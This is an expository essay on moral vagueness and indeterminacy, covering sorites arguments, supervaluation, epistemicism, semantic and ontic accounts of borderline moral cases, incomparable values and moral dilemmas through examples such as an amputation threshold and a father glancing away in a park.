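# Vagueness, incomparable values and moral dilemmas: which moral questions would ideal reflection leave open?

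## What it means for a moral question to have no settled answer

Some moral questions may have no settled answer even for someone who knows every relevant fact and reasons without mistakes. One candidate is the question of how many people's lives must be at stake before it is permissible to amputate one unwilling person's arm to save them. One life seems too few and a billion seems enough, so it appears that the verdict must change somewhere in between. Yet no number seems to be the right threshold, and it is hard to imagine what anyone could learn that would make 4,211 a better answer than 4,210.

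The amputation case comes from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield's *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016). Schoenfield does not say that the owner of the arm objects, but the case is hard only if he does. The paper also describes a father watching his two-year-old in a park, who may look away for one second but not for five minutes. May he look away for thirty seconds, or for thirty-one? Some moral theories leave no vagueness here. If people must always produce as much pleasure as possible, and amounts of pleasure are perfectly exact, then those amounts determine an exact boundary. If a theory only ranks actions as better or worse, and never calls any of them permissible, then it has no such boundary. Schoenfield suspects that most plausible theories are unlike these two and contain at least some vagueness about what is permissible.

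The amputation question is morally indeterminate if no answer to it is determinately correct. Philosophers have proposed several ways this could happen. A word such as "permissible" may neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply in some cases. Two options may not be equally good even though neither is better. Or two duties may conflict so that every choice is wrong. Other philosophers hold that every moral question has a correct answer, though in some cases nobody can find it.

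### Ignorance, disagreement and indeterminacy

Nobody knows how many lives would justify taking the arm, but that alone doesn't show that the question has no answer. People have often taken a question to be unanswerable when they had only failed to answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* points out that a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, even though the question of where it begins sounds like one with no answer. A surgeon considering the amputation might be unsure because she doesn't know how many people it would save, or because she hasn't thought through whether using one person's body to rescue others differs from merely failing to help him. More evidence would settle the first question, and more thought might settle the second. The moral question is indeterminate only if it would still have no correct answer after she had done both.

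Disagreement is also poor evidence that a moral question has no settled answer. If one surgeon says that a hundred lives are enough and another says ten thousand, one of them may just be wrong. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty lists the usual explanations that ethical realists give for moral disputes (realists, in his broad sense, hold that some moral judgements are true because they represent moral facts): people differ over the non-moral facts, are partial to their own side, or are swayed by an ideology. Some realists add that people differ because the question itself is vague. But people often agree that a vague case is borderline. In Dougherty's example, two people who wonder whether Cornelius, a one-year-old cat, is still a kitten will soon agree that he is a borderline case. Realists who appeal to vagueness still need to explain why well-informed moral judges would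 not do the same about the arm.

Some realists accept the point and distinguish disagreeing from failing to agree. People disagree when one judges that 500 lives are enough to make the amputation permissible and the other judges that they are not. If both think that 500 is a borderline number, they have not agreed that the amputation is permissible or that it is wrong, but they don't disagree either. So a question can be indeterminate without anyone disagreeing about it, and even centuries of disagreement don't show that a question has no answer.

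### Borderline cases and the sorites series

A borderline case of a term is one to which the term, for whatever reason, neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Many cases are borderline only relative to some way of checking. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still in doubt, consult a chart of weight for height. The Stanford entry calls a case an "absolute borderline case" if no possible method of inquiry could settle it. Only absolute borderline cases matter for moral indeterminacy, because a better method would settle the others.

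A term is vague if it has borderline cases. The vagueness often comes from a quantity that varies by degrees, such as the number of lives or the seconds of inattention, but it can also arise without one. Dougherty imagines that a morally responsible person is someone with a cluster of capacities, including rationality, self-governance and the ability to act on ethical reasons, and considers Jones, who has some of them and lacks others. Jones may be a borderline case without falling at any particular point on a scale.

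Where there is a scale, though, it generates a paradox. A sorites series is a chain of cases, each minutely different from the last, that leads from a clear case of a term to a clear non-case. Lined up by number of lives, the amputations form such a series, and they support this argument:

1. It is impermissible to amputate the arm to save one life.
2. If it is impermissible to amputate the arm to save *n* lives, it is impermissible to amputate it to save *n* + 1.
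3. Therefore it is impermissible to amputate the arm to save a billion lives.

Anyone who thinks that a billion lives are enough must reject a premise, and since the first looks secure, it has to be the second. But in standard logic, denying that every step in the chain holds means accepting that some step fails, so there is a number *n* such that *n* lives are too few and *n* + 1 are enough. Avoiding the absurd conclusion therefore means accepting an exact boundary, at which one more life makes a wrong act permissible. Dougherty gives a parallel argument about a choice between destroying a cat and destroying a zygote that is growing in an incubator. The steps are milliseconds of development, and the conclusion is that one may kill a three-year-old child rather than a cat.

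### Supervaluation

One way out starts by asking what would be true if speakers did fix a boundary. A precisification is one admissible way of making a vague term exact. For "permissible", applied to the arm, each precisification sets a cut-off, the minimum number of lives that must be at stake for the amputation to be permissible. An admissible cut-off has to respect the clear cases, so it can't be one life or two billion. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, argued that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither. Fine's gloss is that "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means." Logicians call this rule supervaluation.

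Suppose that the only admissible cut-offs are 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lives. These numbers are invented, and a realistic list would be far longer. In the results below, "enough" means "enough to make the amputation permissible".

| Sentence | Cut-off 100 | Cut-off 1,000 | Cut-off 10,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lives are enough | false | false | false | determinately false |
| 20,000 lives are enough | true | true | true | determinately true |
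| 500 lives are enough | true | false | false | neither |
| Either 500 lives are enough or they are not | true | true | true | determinately true |
| If 500 lives are enough, so are 5,000 | true | true | true | determinately true |
| 999 lives are not enough but 1,000 are | false | true | false | neither |
| For some *n*, *n* lives are not enough but *n* + 1 are | true | true | true | determinately true |

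A seemingly simpler alternative to cut-offs is to give borderline sentences a third truth value, "indefinite", with rules for combining it with the other two. Fine's main objection is that no such rules can respect the logical connections between borderline sentences. His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red that is also borderline small. "The blob is pink and red" is false, since nothing can be both, while "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite, though both sentences join two indefinite parts. The same problem arises with the arm. "500 lives are enough" and "5,000 lives are enough" are both unsettled on the three cut-offs, and so is the claim that both numbers are enough. But the claim that 500 are enough and 5,000 are not is false on all three, although its parts are equally unsettled. A rule that uses only the values of the parts would have to give both claims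 the same value.

The last two rows of the table deal with the sorites argument. Its second premise is false wherever the cut-off is drawn, so a supervaluationist can reject it and keep standard logic. She then has to say that there is a number at which one more life makes the difference, but that no number is determinately the one. The Stanford entry records the complaint that this is not quite honest, because when pressed she adds that she does not mean there really is a sharp threshold.

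The table starts from an exact list of admissible cut-offs, but it is hard to say whether 30 or 29 belongs on that list. Similarly, twilight separates day from night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. The edge of the borderline region seems to be as blurred as the original boundary. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and some of them think it is an illusion.

### Three explanations and a test

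The three standard explanations of why words have borderline cases trace them to our knowledge, to our language, or to the facts.

According to epistemicism, the boundary is exact, but we cannot know where it lies. Either 500 lives are enough or they are not, and the case is borderline only because we cannot know which. Samuel Clarke said something close to this in lectures of 1704–5, which Dougherty quotes. Clarke said that two colours as different as black and white can blend so gradually that even a skilful eye cannot find where one ends, and he thought that right and wrong were like that in a few perplexing cases.

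On a semantic explanation, the facts are exact but the word's meaning is incomplete. Fine illustrates this with an invented predicate, "nice". A number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. These rules do not cover 14. Studying the number would not reveal whether it is nice, though speakers could create an answer by adding a rule. On this view, the use of "permissible" similarly leaves the middle of the amputation series undecided.

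The remaining explanation is ontic vagueness, vagueness in how things are. In the case of the arm, this would mean that morality itself leaves it unsettled whether 500 lives are enough, and that a language with a sharp boundary would misdescribe morality. Elizabeth Barnes gave the standard test in a 2014 paper, and Schoenfield adopts it: vagueness is ontic if it "would remain even if we spoke a perfect language and were omniscient". A perfect language here contains all and only the predicates needed for a complete and accurate description of fundamental reality. If the question about the 500 lives would still be unsettled for someone who knew everything and spoke such a language, neither ignorance nor loose wording can be the reason.

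An earlier version of the test, in Barnes and Williams (2009), *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, is to make everything that a sentence represents exact and see whether any indefiniteness might remain that does not reduce to facts about what people know. Barnes and Williams also answer critics who say they cannot understand what indefiniteness in the world would be. Everyone, young children included, can recognise that it is indefinite whether a certain man is bald. The ontic view adds only that in some cases the source is the world rather than how people represent it, and a person can understand that claim and think it false. Ignorance, language and the facts might each contribute to a single case. Barnes's test supplies a definition, but nobody is omniscient or speaks the perfect language, so whether the amputation case would pass has to be argued indirectly.

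### Options that resist comparison, and duties that conflict

A question about value might lack an answer even if none of its words are vague. Values are incommensurable if they cannot be reduced to one common measure, and people sometimes say this of liberty and equality. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) uses an example from Greek mathematics to show that incommensurability does not imply incomparability. No unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, yet the diagonal is longer. Similarly, an arm and a life may share no unit of value even though a billion lives outweigh an arm. Incomparability does imply incommensurability, because options that cannot be ranked cannot have places on one numerical scale.

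The usual example of incomparable options comes from Joseph Raz. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Ruth Chang holds that such careers can be compared by a fourth relation, parity, in addition to better, worse and equally good. Whether two careers are comparable can also depend on the respect in which they are compared. One may clearly offer more financial stability while the two remain incomparable in the sense of purpose they would give.

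The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Dilemmas* defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. A common example is the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, who is forced by a concentration-camp guard to choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses to choose, both will die.

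### Ideal reflection

Ideal reflection is reasoning about what is right or good with full information, no errors and as much time as needed. There are two well-known models of it. In 1952, Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Roughly, an act is right if such an observer would approve of it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a procedure. A reasoner starts from considered judgements about cases, looks for principles that fit them, and revises judgements or principles until they cohere, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium. If there is an exact number of lives that justifies taking the arm, the omniscient speaker in Barnes's test knows it by stipulation, whereas Firth's observer and Rawls's reasoner would have to work it out.

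## The view that there is always an answer, even if no one can know it

Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, compared the usual picture of a vague concept to a blurred shadow. The shadow clearly covers some of the ground and clearly misses the rest, with a strip in between where the blur is real. Epistemicists instead hold that every vague word has an exact boundary, but that people cannot know where it is. If they are right about moral words, whether the father in the park may look away from his two-year-old for thirty seconds has a correct answer, even if no one will ever find it.

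Most philosophers don't hold this view, known as the epistemic view of vagueness. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers around the world whether vagueness is epistemic, semantic or metaphysical. Of the roughly 1,430 who gave a view, 24% accepted or leaned towards the epistemic answer, 52% the semantic and 21% the metaphysical. Some endorsed more than one answer, and the shares who endorsed only one were 16%, 43% and 15% respectively. The question was about vagueness in general, though, and someone might explain the vagueness of "bald" differently from that of "wrong".

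### One unknown step

The best argument for epistemicism comes from logic. Epistemicists apply two standard principles to borderline cases. By excluded middle, either the father may look away for thirty seconds or it is not the case that he may. By bivalence, the sentence "He may look away for thirty seconds" is either true or false. Fine's supervaluationist keeps excluded middle but gives up bivalence.

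*Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (Hawthorne 2022) proves that the father's case has a sharp cutoff, as standard logic already implied for the arm. Since he may look away for 1 second but not for 300, there is some number *n* such that he may look away for *n* seconds but not for *n* + 1. Epistemicists take this result literally and hold that there is a longest time he may look away, though nobody knows how long it is.

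Philosophers who dislike this conclusion have tried dropping excluded middle, adding a third truth value, or letting sentences be true to a degree. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, considers the drawbacks of all such changes to logic too great. Supervaluationists keep the reasoning in the proof, so they must accept its conclusion. Timothy Williamson, whose book *Vagueness* (1994) did the most to popularise epistemicism, pressed this point against them. Many people reject an exact boundary because they find it incredible that a single grain could turn a non-heap into a heap, but supervaluationists also assert that some grain does.

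### Why a correct guess is not knowledge

If there is a longest permissible glance, why can't anyone discover it? Williamson's answer relies on the idea that a belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been false. Suppose that being bald is having fewer than 3,832 hairs on one's scalp, and that someone says so. What "bald" means depends on how people use it, and they could easily have used it slightly differently, so that it meant having fewer than 3,831 hairs. The speaker would then have used the same words and been wrong, so he was right only by luck. Philosophers call this sensitivity of meaning to tiny changes in use "semantic plasticity".

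The father's case works the same way. Suppose the longest permissible glance is 41 seconds, and a neighbour correctly says that it is 41. If people had been a little stricter in what they called permissible, the word would have stood for a slightly different property, with its boundary at 40 seconds, and her statement would have been false. This doesn't make the father's duty depend on how people talk, because a 41-second glance would still have had the property that "permissible" actually stands for.

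Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor pointed out that this explanation answers two standard complaints against epistemicism, and Schoenfield agrees that an epistemicist needs some answer to them. The first complaint is that if there were a boundary, somebody ought to be able to say where it is. The second is that vagueness seems different from ordinary ignorance. For example, nobody knows how many stars there are in the universe, but not because a slight shift in usage would have changed what the words mean.

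Williamson allowed that a creature with far greater cognitive powers than ours might know the answer in cases that are borderline for us, and Hawthorne adds that people could then learn it by asking the creature. People's ignorance of a fact can also depend on how they describe it. In some contexts, the vague description "the greatest prime number much less than 100" and the exact description "the prime number between 72 and 78" both refer to 73. Similarly, people who can't know a moral fact when they describe it with "permissible" might in principle be able to know it under a more exact description, although it is hard to think what that description would be in the father's case.

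### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

Ronald Dworkin defended the search for right answers without any theory of vagueness. In *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It* (1996), he argued that philosophers often confuse being uncertain about a question with judging that it has no right answer. Imagine four people discussing the father's thirty seconds. Anna thinks that what he did was permissible, and Ben thinks it was wrong. Carla can't decide. Dev says that there is no right answer. Dev has made a claim about morality that contradicts both Anna and Ben, so his position is not just a more careful version of Carla's. If he is right, Ben is mistaken to condemn the father. Dev therefore needs a moral argument as much as Anna and Ben do. Someone who has weighed the reasons and found neither side stronger is so far entitled only to be undecided, like Carla.

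Dworkin's argument is about who has the burden of proof. He did not claim that every moral question has an answer, and Dev might be able to meet the burden by arguing that the relevant reasons are the child's safety, the father's own needs and the presence of other adults, and that none of them distinguishes thirty seconds from thirty-one. An epistemicist can reply that a pair of scales tips at some grain of sand even though no grain is special. But scales tip because the grains have exact weights, and one of Dev's doubts is whether moral reasons do too. Dworkin's argument shows that "I can't tell" does not by itself establish "there is no answer", but it doesn't settle whether Carla or Dev is right about the father.

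The way people treat hard moral questions looks at first like evidence that those questions have hidden answers. In *Vagueness, Normativity, and Inescapable Questions*, Sud imagines Regina, who has promised to go to a friend's party and on the way meets a stranger who needs help. She should keep her promise if the stranger's need is minor and help if it is serious. In some cases between these, it is unclear what she should do, even to someone who knows all the relevant considerations. Regina can still sensibly wonder what she should do, and she may go on wondering long after the party. People don't wonder like this about whether a borderline bald man is bald. They drop the question once they know how his hair is distributed, and anyone still curious whether he is *really* bald would seem confused.

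An epistemicist could welcome what Sud says about Regina and treat her curiosity as a response to a real but hidden fact. But according to epistemicism there is a hidden fact about the bald man too, and it is sensible to be curious about things one will never find out, such as the exact temperature at the hottest point inside the sun. So epistemicists have to explain why curiosity about the bald man seems confused. Sud explains both cases differently. He thinks that the rules for using vague concepts are incoherent, which gives people a reason to refuse to ask certain questions with them. Regina has the same reason, but she can't avoid asking what she should do, because she has to decide. On this explanation, her question stays open because she has a choice to make, so its staying open is not a sign of a hidden answer.

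### The linguistic anthropologist

Schoenfield uses a case to argue that moral boundaries can't depend on usage in the way Williamson needs. Cheryl is 150 days pregnant, and carrying the pregnancy to term would mean missing a holiday that she and her partner have planned with friends. Schoenfield supposes that an abortion for this reason is permissible after one day and impermissible after nine months. The couple are agonising over the decision when a linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how people in their community use the word "permissible". Both are expert philosophers of language, and they work out that the data fit only boundaries that allow the abortion. They conclude, with relief, that it is permissible.

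Data about how people use words would be a strange way to settle a moral question. Schoenfield thinks few people would object to settling who is bald this way, because nobody agonises over that. But if small shifts in the use of "permissible" would move its boundary, then it seems that someone who learned enough about its use could work out where the boundary is. Schoenfield grants that this would be extremely difficult, and thinks it implausible that it could work even in principle. She also uses the case in her argument against accounts that trace moral vagueness to language.

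Hawthorne replies that the objection misunderstands Williamson. A word's meaning depends on its use, but it doesn't follow that anyone can work out the meaning from the use. Whether a person is thin depends on her measurements, but someone who knew all of them might still be unable to say whether she is thin. Similarly, Cheryl would need to know some principle of the form "if people use the word in exactly this way, then this abortion is permissible". For an epistemicist, that principle can be true but as unknowable as the original verdict, because a slight change in the meaning of "permissible" would make it false. A word's meaning also depends partly on the speakers' surroundings, which the folders leave out. And even if the anthropologist could identify the property that "permissible" stands for, Cheryl would still have to find out whether this abortion has it.

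A referee asked Hawthorne about a being that knew every physical fact and exactly how meaning depends on those facts. Hawthorne accepts that Cheryl should believe such a being if it told her that the abortion was permissible. He sees nothing odd in that, because the being would have done far more than survey speakers. Domosławski (2022) has defended and refined Williamson's account of how words, including moral words, get their meanings.

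Hawthorne seems right that the folders wouldn't help. But Schoenfield also asks why Cheryl should care where the boundary is, and that part of her worry survives. She raises it against a proposal that Kearns and Magidor treat with some sympathy, on which only luck explains why a vague word picks out one property rather than another. If Cheryl wants an abortion, why should luck of this kind stop her? The same question arises for Williamson. If Cheryl's neighbours had spoken slightly differently, "permissible" would have stood for a property with a slightly different boundary, perhaps on the other side of her case. Moral realists will find it awkward that only usage makes the actual property the one that matters.

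Sorensen's version of epistemicism doesn't appeal to usage. He holds that nothing in the world makes borderline truths true, so a would-be knower has nothing to be connected to. Schoenfield objects that this could explain ignorance only of the kinds of truths that people learn through causal contact with the world. Moral realists don't usually think that people learn moral truths this way.

Realists can instead say that the boundary stays put when usage changes slightly. *Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) describes a view on which moral words resemble "orangutan". Because orangutans form a natural kind, the word refers to that kind even if people misapply it at the edges. If "permissible" likewise refers to a moral kind, slightly different usage wouldn't change which property it refers to, and the anthropologist's folders would be irrelevant. The father's limit would be unknown for a more ordinary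 reason, much as people can't see the length of a rod to the nearest nanometre. Hawthorne points out that, on Williamson's account of vagueness, "permissible" would then not be vague at all. Cheryl's question would still have an answer. But this realist must believe that one boundary between the permissible and the impermissible is special regardless of how anyone talks. Hawthorne finds this kind of idea tempting about consciousness, where there seems to be a single phenomenon that a creature either has or lacks. It is much harder to believe about how many seconds a parent may look at his phone.

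### Right and wrong a nanosecond apart

The proof about the father works for nanoseconds as well as seconds. So there are two glances, one a nanosecond longer than the other, and only the shorter is permissible. Cristian Constantinescu objected in 2014 that this is unjust, because a fully informed judge would praise the father for one glance and blame him for the other, although the two are almost identical. Similarly, in Dougherty's choice between a cat and a developing zygote, two embryos that differ only microscopically fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

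Watson tries to keep bivalence without exact boundaries. He suggests that in the grey zone the cases to which a vague word applies are scattered at random among those to which it doesn't, so no single point separates the two groups. His examples include heads of hair and speeds. Applied to the father, the proposal could mean that he may look away for 42 seconds but not for 41, even though the cases are otherwise the same. Similarly, 500 lives might be enough to justify taking the arm when 5,000 are not. Even if the proposal works for "fast", it looks worse for morality than an exact boundary.

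Hawthorne accepts the boundary but questions whether it creates an injustice. Constantinescu's principle can't forbid every difference in treatment between nearly identical cases, because applying it repeatedly along the series would then require the same treatment for a one-second glance and a five-minute one. Constantinescu also offers a more general principle, that things can't differ greatly in a respect that depends on others in which they hardly differ. Hawthorne replies with the example of two sets of fifty tables, one with perfectly flat tops and the other with vanishingly small bumps. The sets are physically almost the same, but they differ greatly in how many perfectly flat tops they contain.

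The contrast between praise and blame is also exaggerated. A father who only just stays within the limit hardly deserves praise, because he doesn't know that he has stayed within it and his glance may show that he isn't reliably careful. If he only just exceeds the limit, he doesn't know that he has, which is much less bad than knowingly neglecting a child. So even if the boundary affects how people should react, the effect can be small.

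Hawthorne thinks the more interesting lesson of the sorites here is about whether morality contains cliffs. A continuity thesis about a morally important scale, such as how much admiration a person deserves, is the claim that its values change smoothly across a series of possible situations in which the physical facts change smoothly. On a graph of how much admiration the father deserves against the length of his glance, the line slopes down through the boundary of the permissible if continuity holds, but may drop suddenly there if it fails. Hawthorne formulates similar theses about the value of whole worlds, the moral worth of people, how meaningful their lives are, and the value of successive moments.

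The line between life and death is vague. If epistemicism is right about it, there is an exact moment of death, but the word "death" could easily have picked out many neighbouring moments instead, and none of them is physically or metaphysically special. Hawthorne finds it natural to conclude that when the last living creature in the world dies, value declines in a curve around that time, even though it seems obvious that it would drop at the instant of death. He would make an exception for consciousness if there really is a last moment at which a creature is conscious, because then something important does stop all at once.

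Another of Hawthorne's examples is a person who has always wanted a fantastic kitchen and improves an ordinary one over many years. At some point a little extra sparkle on the surfaces makes it fantastic. It would be silly for the owner to say, looking back, that a sudden burst of pride was appropriate at that moment, whenever it was. Hawthorne suggests that the same may be true of parents whose child slowly becomes evil. They need not think that their disgust should have suddenly increased on the day the word "evil" first applied.

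Someone who believes in cliffs can reply that the relevant words shift their meanings together. If "evil" had a slightly different meaning, "how fitting is it to hate him?" would too, so the cliff would always coincide with the boundary. Hawthorne finds this implausible for the kitchen and doubtful for the evil child, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it.

If he is right about continuity, epistemicism becomes easier to accept. There can be an exact point at which the father's glance becomes wrong, and a nanosecond on either side of it will make almost no difference to anything that matters, so the father has much less reason to worry about which answer to his question is right. But epistemicism is then less useful to people who wanted a right answer because they thought a great deal depended on it. Clarke held that right and wrong are "totally and essentially different", though he accepted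 that nobody can always find the boundary. The continuity view denies that they are so different close to the boundary.

### Obligations that no one can know

In *Vague Value*, Dougherty asks how many cents a person must be willing to spend on a taxi to keep a promise to be punctual. It is hard to imagine anyone knowing the exact minimum. But many philosophers think that moral facts must be able to guide action, and a fact that nobody can know seems unable to guide anyone. Constantinescu similarly argues that a consideration is a reason for a person to act only if, with her powers of reasoning improved as far as possible, she could come to know a justification based on it.

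Hawthorne first replies that epistemicists aren't the only ones with this problem. The proof about the father established that for some *n* he may look away for *n* seconds but not for *n* + 1. Nobody is in a position to know which number this is, so there is a moral truth which nobody is in a position to know. Supervaluationists who accept the reasoning are also committed to that sentence. Anyone who finds this conclusion intolerable has to give up some standard rule of inference. Some philosophers do so openly, but Hawthorne complains that Dougherty and Constantinescu don't say which rules they would use instead.

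This challenge is fair, but it doesn't put the two views in quite the same position. A supervaluationist can accept the sentence and still deny that any number is determinately the father's limit, so on her view nothing determinate is hidden from him. An epistemicist believes there is a definite limit, which the father could exceed with no way of knowing it, and that is what made the objection seem serious.

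Hawthorne's second answer is that a person can respond to a possibility without knowing whether it is actual. The father can think it fairly likely that forty seconds is too long, fear that it is, and look up sooner to be safe. Cheryl can be seriously concerned that an abortion at 150 days would be wrong. If she knows that the case is borderline, Hawthorne sees little point in her deliberating for weeks, since she won't find the answer, but he doesn't tell her to stop caring. So an obligation can influence what people do even if nobody can know that they have it.

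Roy Sorensen had argued that there can be such obligations in *Unknowable Obligations* (1995), and Theodore Sider replied the same year. In Sorensen's opening example, you face two buttons, one that will destroy the city of Greensboro and one that will save it, and you can't tell which is which. Sorensen held that you ought to press the button that saves the city, even though you can only guess. Many people would say instead that you ought to do whatever is most sensible given what you know, and that you could be blameless if the city were destroyed. The example doesn't involve vagueness, and you would need only one more fact to know which button to press. The father, by contrast, already has all the ordinary facts about the park and his daughter, and a more exact stopwatch wouldn't help him.

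A better mind could help the father, at least if Williamson is right that a sufficiently powerful one might know the boundary. This matters for Constantinescu's requirement, which concerns only what a person could know if her reasoning were improved as far as possible. The father's exact limit may meet that requirement if enough improvement could turn him into Williamson's superior being. But if it would only make him a human being who makes no mistakes, he would still be guessing.

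## The view that moral borderline cases are unsettled in language or in fact

On the semantic account of vagueness, the father in the park has no exact limit to discover, because nobody ever gave "permissible" an exact meaning. As people use the word, a one-second glance away from a two-year-old is permissible and a five-minute one is not, but their usage doesn't settle exactly where the limit falls in between. David Lewis called this "semantic indecision" and said, in a passage Dougherty quotes, that vague speakers "have not troubled to settle" which of a range of precise meanings they intend. Limits of 30 and 40 seconds may be equally good ways of making "permissible" precise.

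Speakers needn't be lazy to use vague words, though Lewis makes them sound that way. Dougherty points out that people may need vague colour words because their eyes and minds can't sort shades more finely. Perhaps nobody could use an exact word for permissible glances either.

### Why "bald" is easier than "wrong"

Some apples, such as Kidd's Orange Red, are borderline cases of red. Schoenfield remarks that someone who has examined such an apple and measured the light it reflects won't lie awake wondering whether it is really red. The semantic account explains why, since the only thing left to learn is how people use the word "red", which isn't a fact about the apple. A driver who has just passed a traffic light may care a great deal whether it was red, but she is missing a fact about the light.

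People do worry about borderline moral cases. Moral words also seem to keep their meaning when people apply them differently. If a community called men "bald" more readily than English speakers do, its word would cover more men, but we wouldn't say its members were mistaken about baldness. A second community might blame people for what it calls "wrong", as English speakers do, but be more willing to accept taking one person's arm to save others. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons introduced imaginary communities like the second in the early 1990s, under the name "moral twin earth". *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness* (Sud 2019) says that, intuitively, such a community's word "wrong" applies to the same acts as ours. So the second community disagrees with us about whether taking the arm is wrong, whereas the first only uses "bald" differently. A semantic account of "wrong" therefore has to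 explain how the word can keep its meaning despite such differences in use and still lack an exact meaning.

Moral vagueness might come from the vagueness of ordinary descriptive words. For example, it may be unclear whether one may destroy a nineteen-week embryo because it is unclear whether the embryo is a person, and "person" is vague in the way that "red" is. Dougherty thinks this explanation is viable but much more controversial than it looks. It assumes that what moral words refer to depends on what certain descriptive words refer to, which goes beyond the widely accepted principle that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. The explanation also doesn't obviously help with the amputation, where it is unclear whether 500 lives are enough even though "500 lives" is an exact description.

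### Two communities in the park

Schoenfield argues that if robust moral realism is true and there is moral vagueness, then the vagueness is ontic. Robust moral realists believe that moral truths are necessary and that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world, regardless of how people think or talk about them. Schoenfield argues by elimination, ruling out epistemic and purely semantic explanations of the vagueness. By Barnes's test, ontic vagueness would remain even for an omniscient speaker of a perfect language.

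Against the semantic explanation, she imagines a community called Liberal that is almost exactly like ours. We unhesitatingly call it impermissible for a father in these circumstances to look away for 50 seconds, while people in Liberal unhesitatingly call it permissible. On a *shifty* view of "permissible", a father in Liberal who says "I may look away for 50 seconds" says something true, because small differences in how a community uses the word change what it refers to. On a *rigid* view, what he says is false, because the word refers to the same thing in both communities and he has misapplied it.

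A realist who takes the shifty view can't say that Liberal's customs have made the long glance permissible. Customs do affect some duties, such as the duty not to be rude, but a realist won't think that they settle every borderline case. She has to say instead that the Liberal father's word means something slightly different from ours. This is consistent with realism, at least in principle, because his glance is still impermissible even though his word doesn't refer to permissibility. But it implies that if he and one of our fathers argue about a 50-second glance, they aren't really disagreeing, since they mean different things. Schoenfield's main objection, though, is the one about the linguistic anthropologist. If the shifty view were true, Cheryl could learn from survey data whether her abortion was permissible.

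One objection is that every theory has this consequence. An abortion is permissible if and only if the word "permissible" is true of it, so anyone who learned exactly what the word refers to would learn the answer. Schoenfield replies that on a rigid view Cheryl couldn't learn what the word refers to from surveys alone. She would also have to find out which property ought to guide people's choices, and it isn't strange that this discovery would settle a moral question.

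### Meanings that stay put

Most vague words are shifty, so someone who takes the rigid view of "permissible" has to explain why its meaning doesn't shift. One proposal is reference magnetism, the theory that words tend to refer to whatever natural grouping most closely fits the way people use them. The earlier comparison with "orangutan" relied on this idea. If permissibility is also a natural grouping, the word could refer to it in both communities. But if permissibility is a single property with an exact boundary, "permissible" has an exact meaning and is not semantically vague.

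A semantic theorist can reply that several groupings are equally natural. Dougherty gives the example of Jasmine, a great ape from whom all living orangutans are descended but who differs slightly from them genetically. A grouping that includes Jasmine and one that leaves her out may be equally natural, in which case it is unsettled whether she is an orangutan. Similarly, there might be many equally natural properties for "permissible" to refer to, with cut-offs from 30 to 40 seconds.

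Schoenfield asks whether a community's usage could narrow this range. If it could, one community might speak in a way that rules out glances of more than 35 seconds and leaves those between 30 and 35 unsettled, while another allows everything up to 35 and leaves only the longer ones unsettled. A father who didn't know which community he lived in could then find out from a survey whether he may look away for 33 seconds, so this is the shifty view again.

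If instead usage couldn't narrow the range, it would be unsettled whether "permissible" covers a 40-second glance even if everyone always agreed, without hesitation, that 40 seconds is too long. If complete agreement can't make the word exact, it is hard to see what could, even in a perfect language. The vagueness would then count as ontic by Barnes's test. Schoenfield adds that reference magnetism doesn't normally work this way. The theory explains why a word refers to a more natural property instead of a less natural one, but not why its reference should be unsettled between equally natural properties when everyone's usage fits only some of them.

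The other proposal is Ralph Wedgwood's conceptual role semantics, on which a moral word gets its meaning from its role in practical reasoning. "Better", for instance, refers to whatever relation makes it correct for someone who accepts "It is better for me to do this than that" to prefer doing this. Two communities that reason in this way mean the same thing by "better", even if they apply it to different cases.

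For it to be vague how many lives make taking the arm better than leaving it, it would have to be unsettled which relation makes the rule of reasoning that defines "better" correct. Choosing between possible rules, such as one for what is better given what the agent knows and one for what is better given all the facts, wouldn't settle that number. Schoenfield points out that, for a robust realist, a complete description of fundamental reality includes moral relations, and according to conceptual role semantics, those are the relations that make the rule correct. So if it is unsettled which relations these are, even the complete description contains a vague word. On this view the words are vague because the facts are, but she doesn't mind if someone calls it semantic, since the words are still vague.

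### What the argument leaves undefended

Schoenfield offers no positive defence of ontic vagueness, and she doesn't expect to persuade people who, like Lewis, find it impossible or unintelligible. She suggests they read her argument as a trilemma for realists. If ignorance, language and the facts all fail to explain moral vagueness, then either robust realism is false or there is no moral vagueness. She also concedes that she has ruled out only the explanations philosophers have proposed, so some combination of ignorance and imperfect language might still explain moral vagueness.

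Barnes and Williams have a theory of unsettled facts. As Dougherty summarises it, there are two possible states of affairs, one in which 500 lives are enough and one in which they are not, and it is unsettled which is actual. Because Barnes and Williams keep bivalence, the proof about the father still works. There is a longest time he may look away, although morality itself doesn't settle how long that is.

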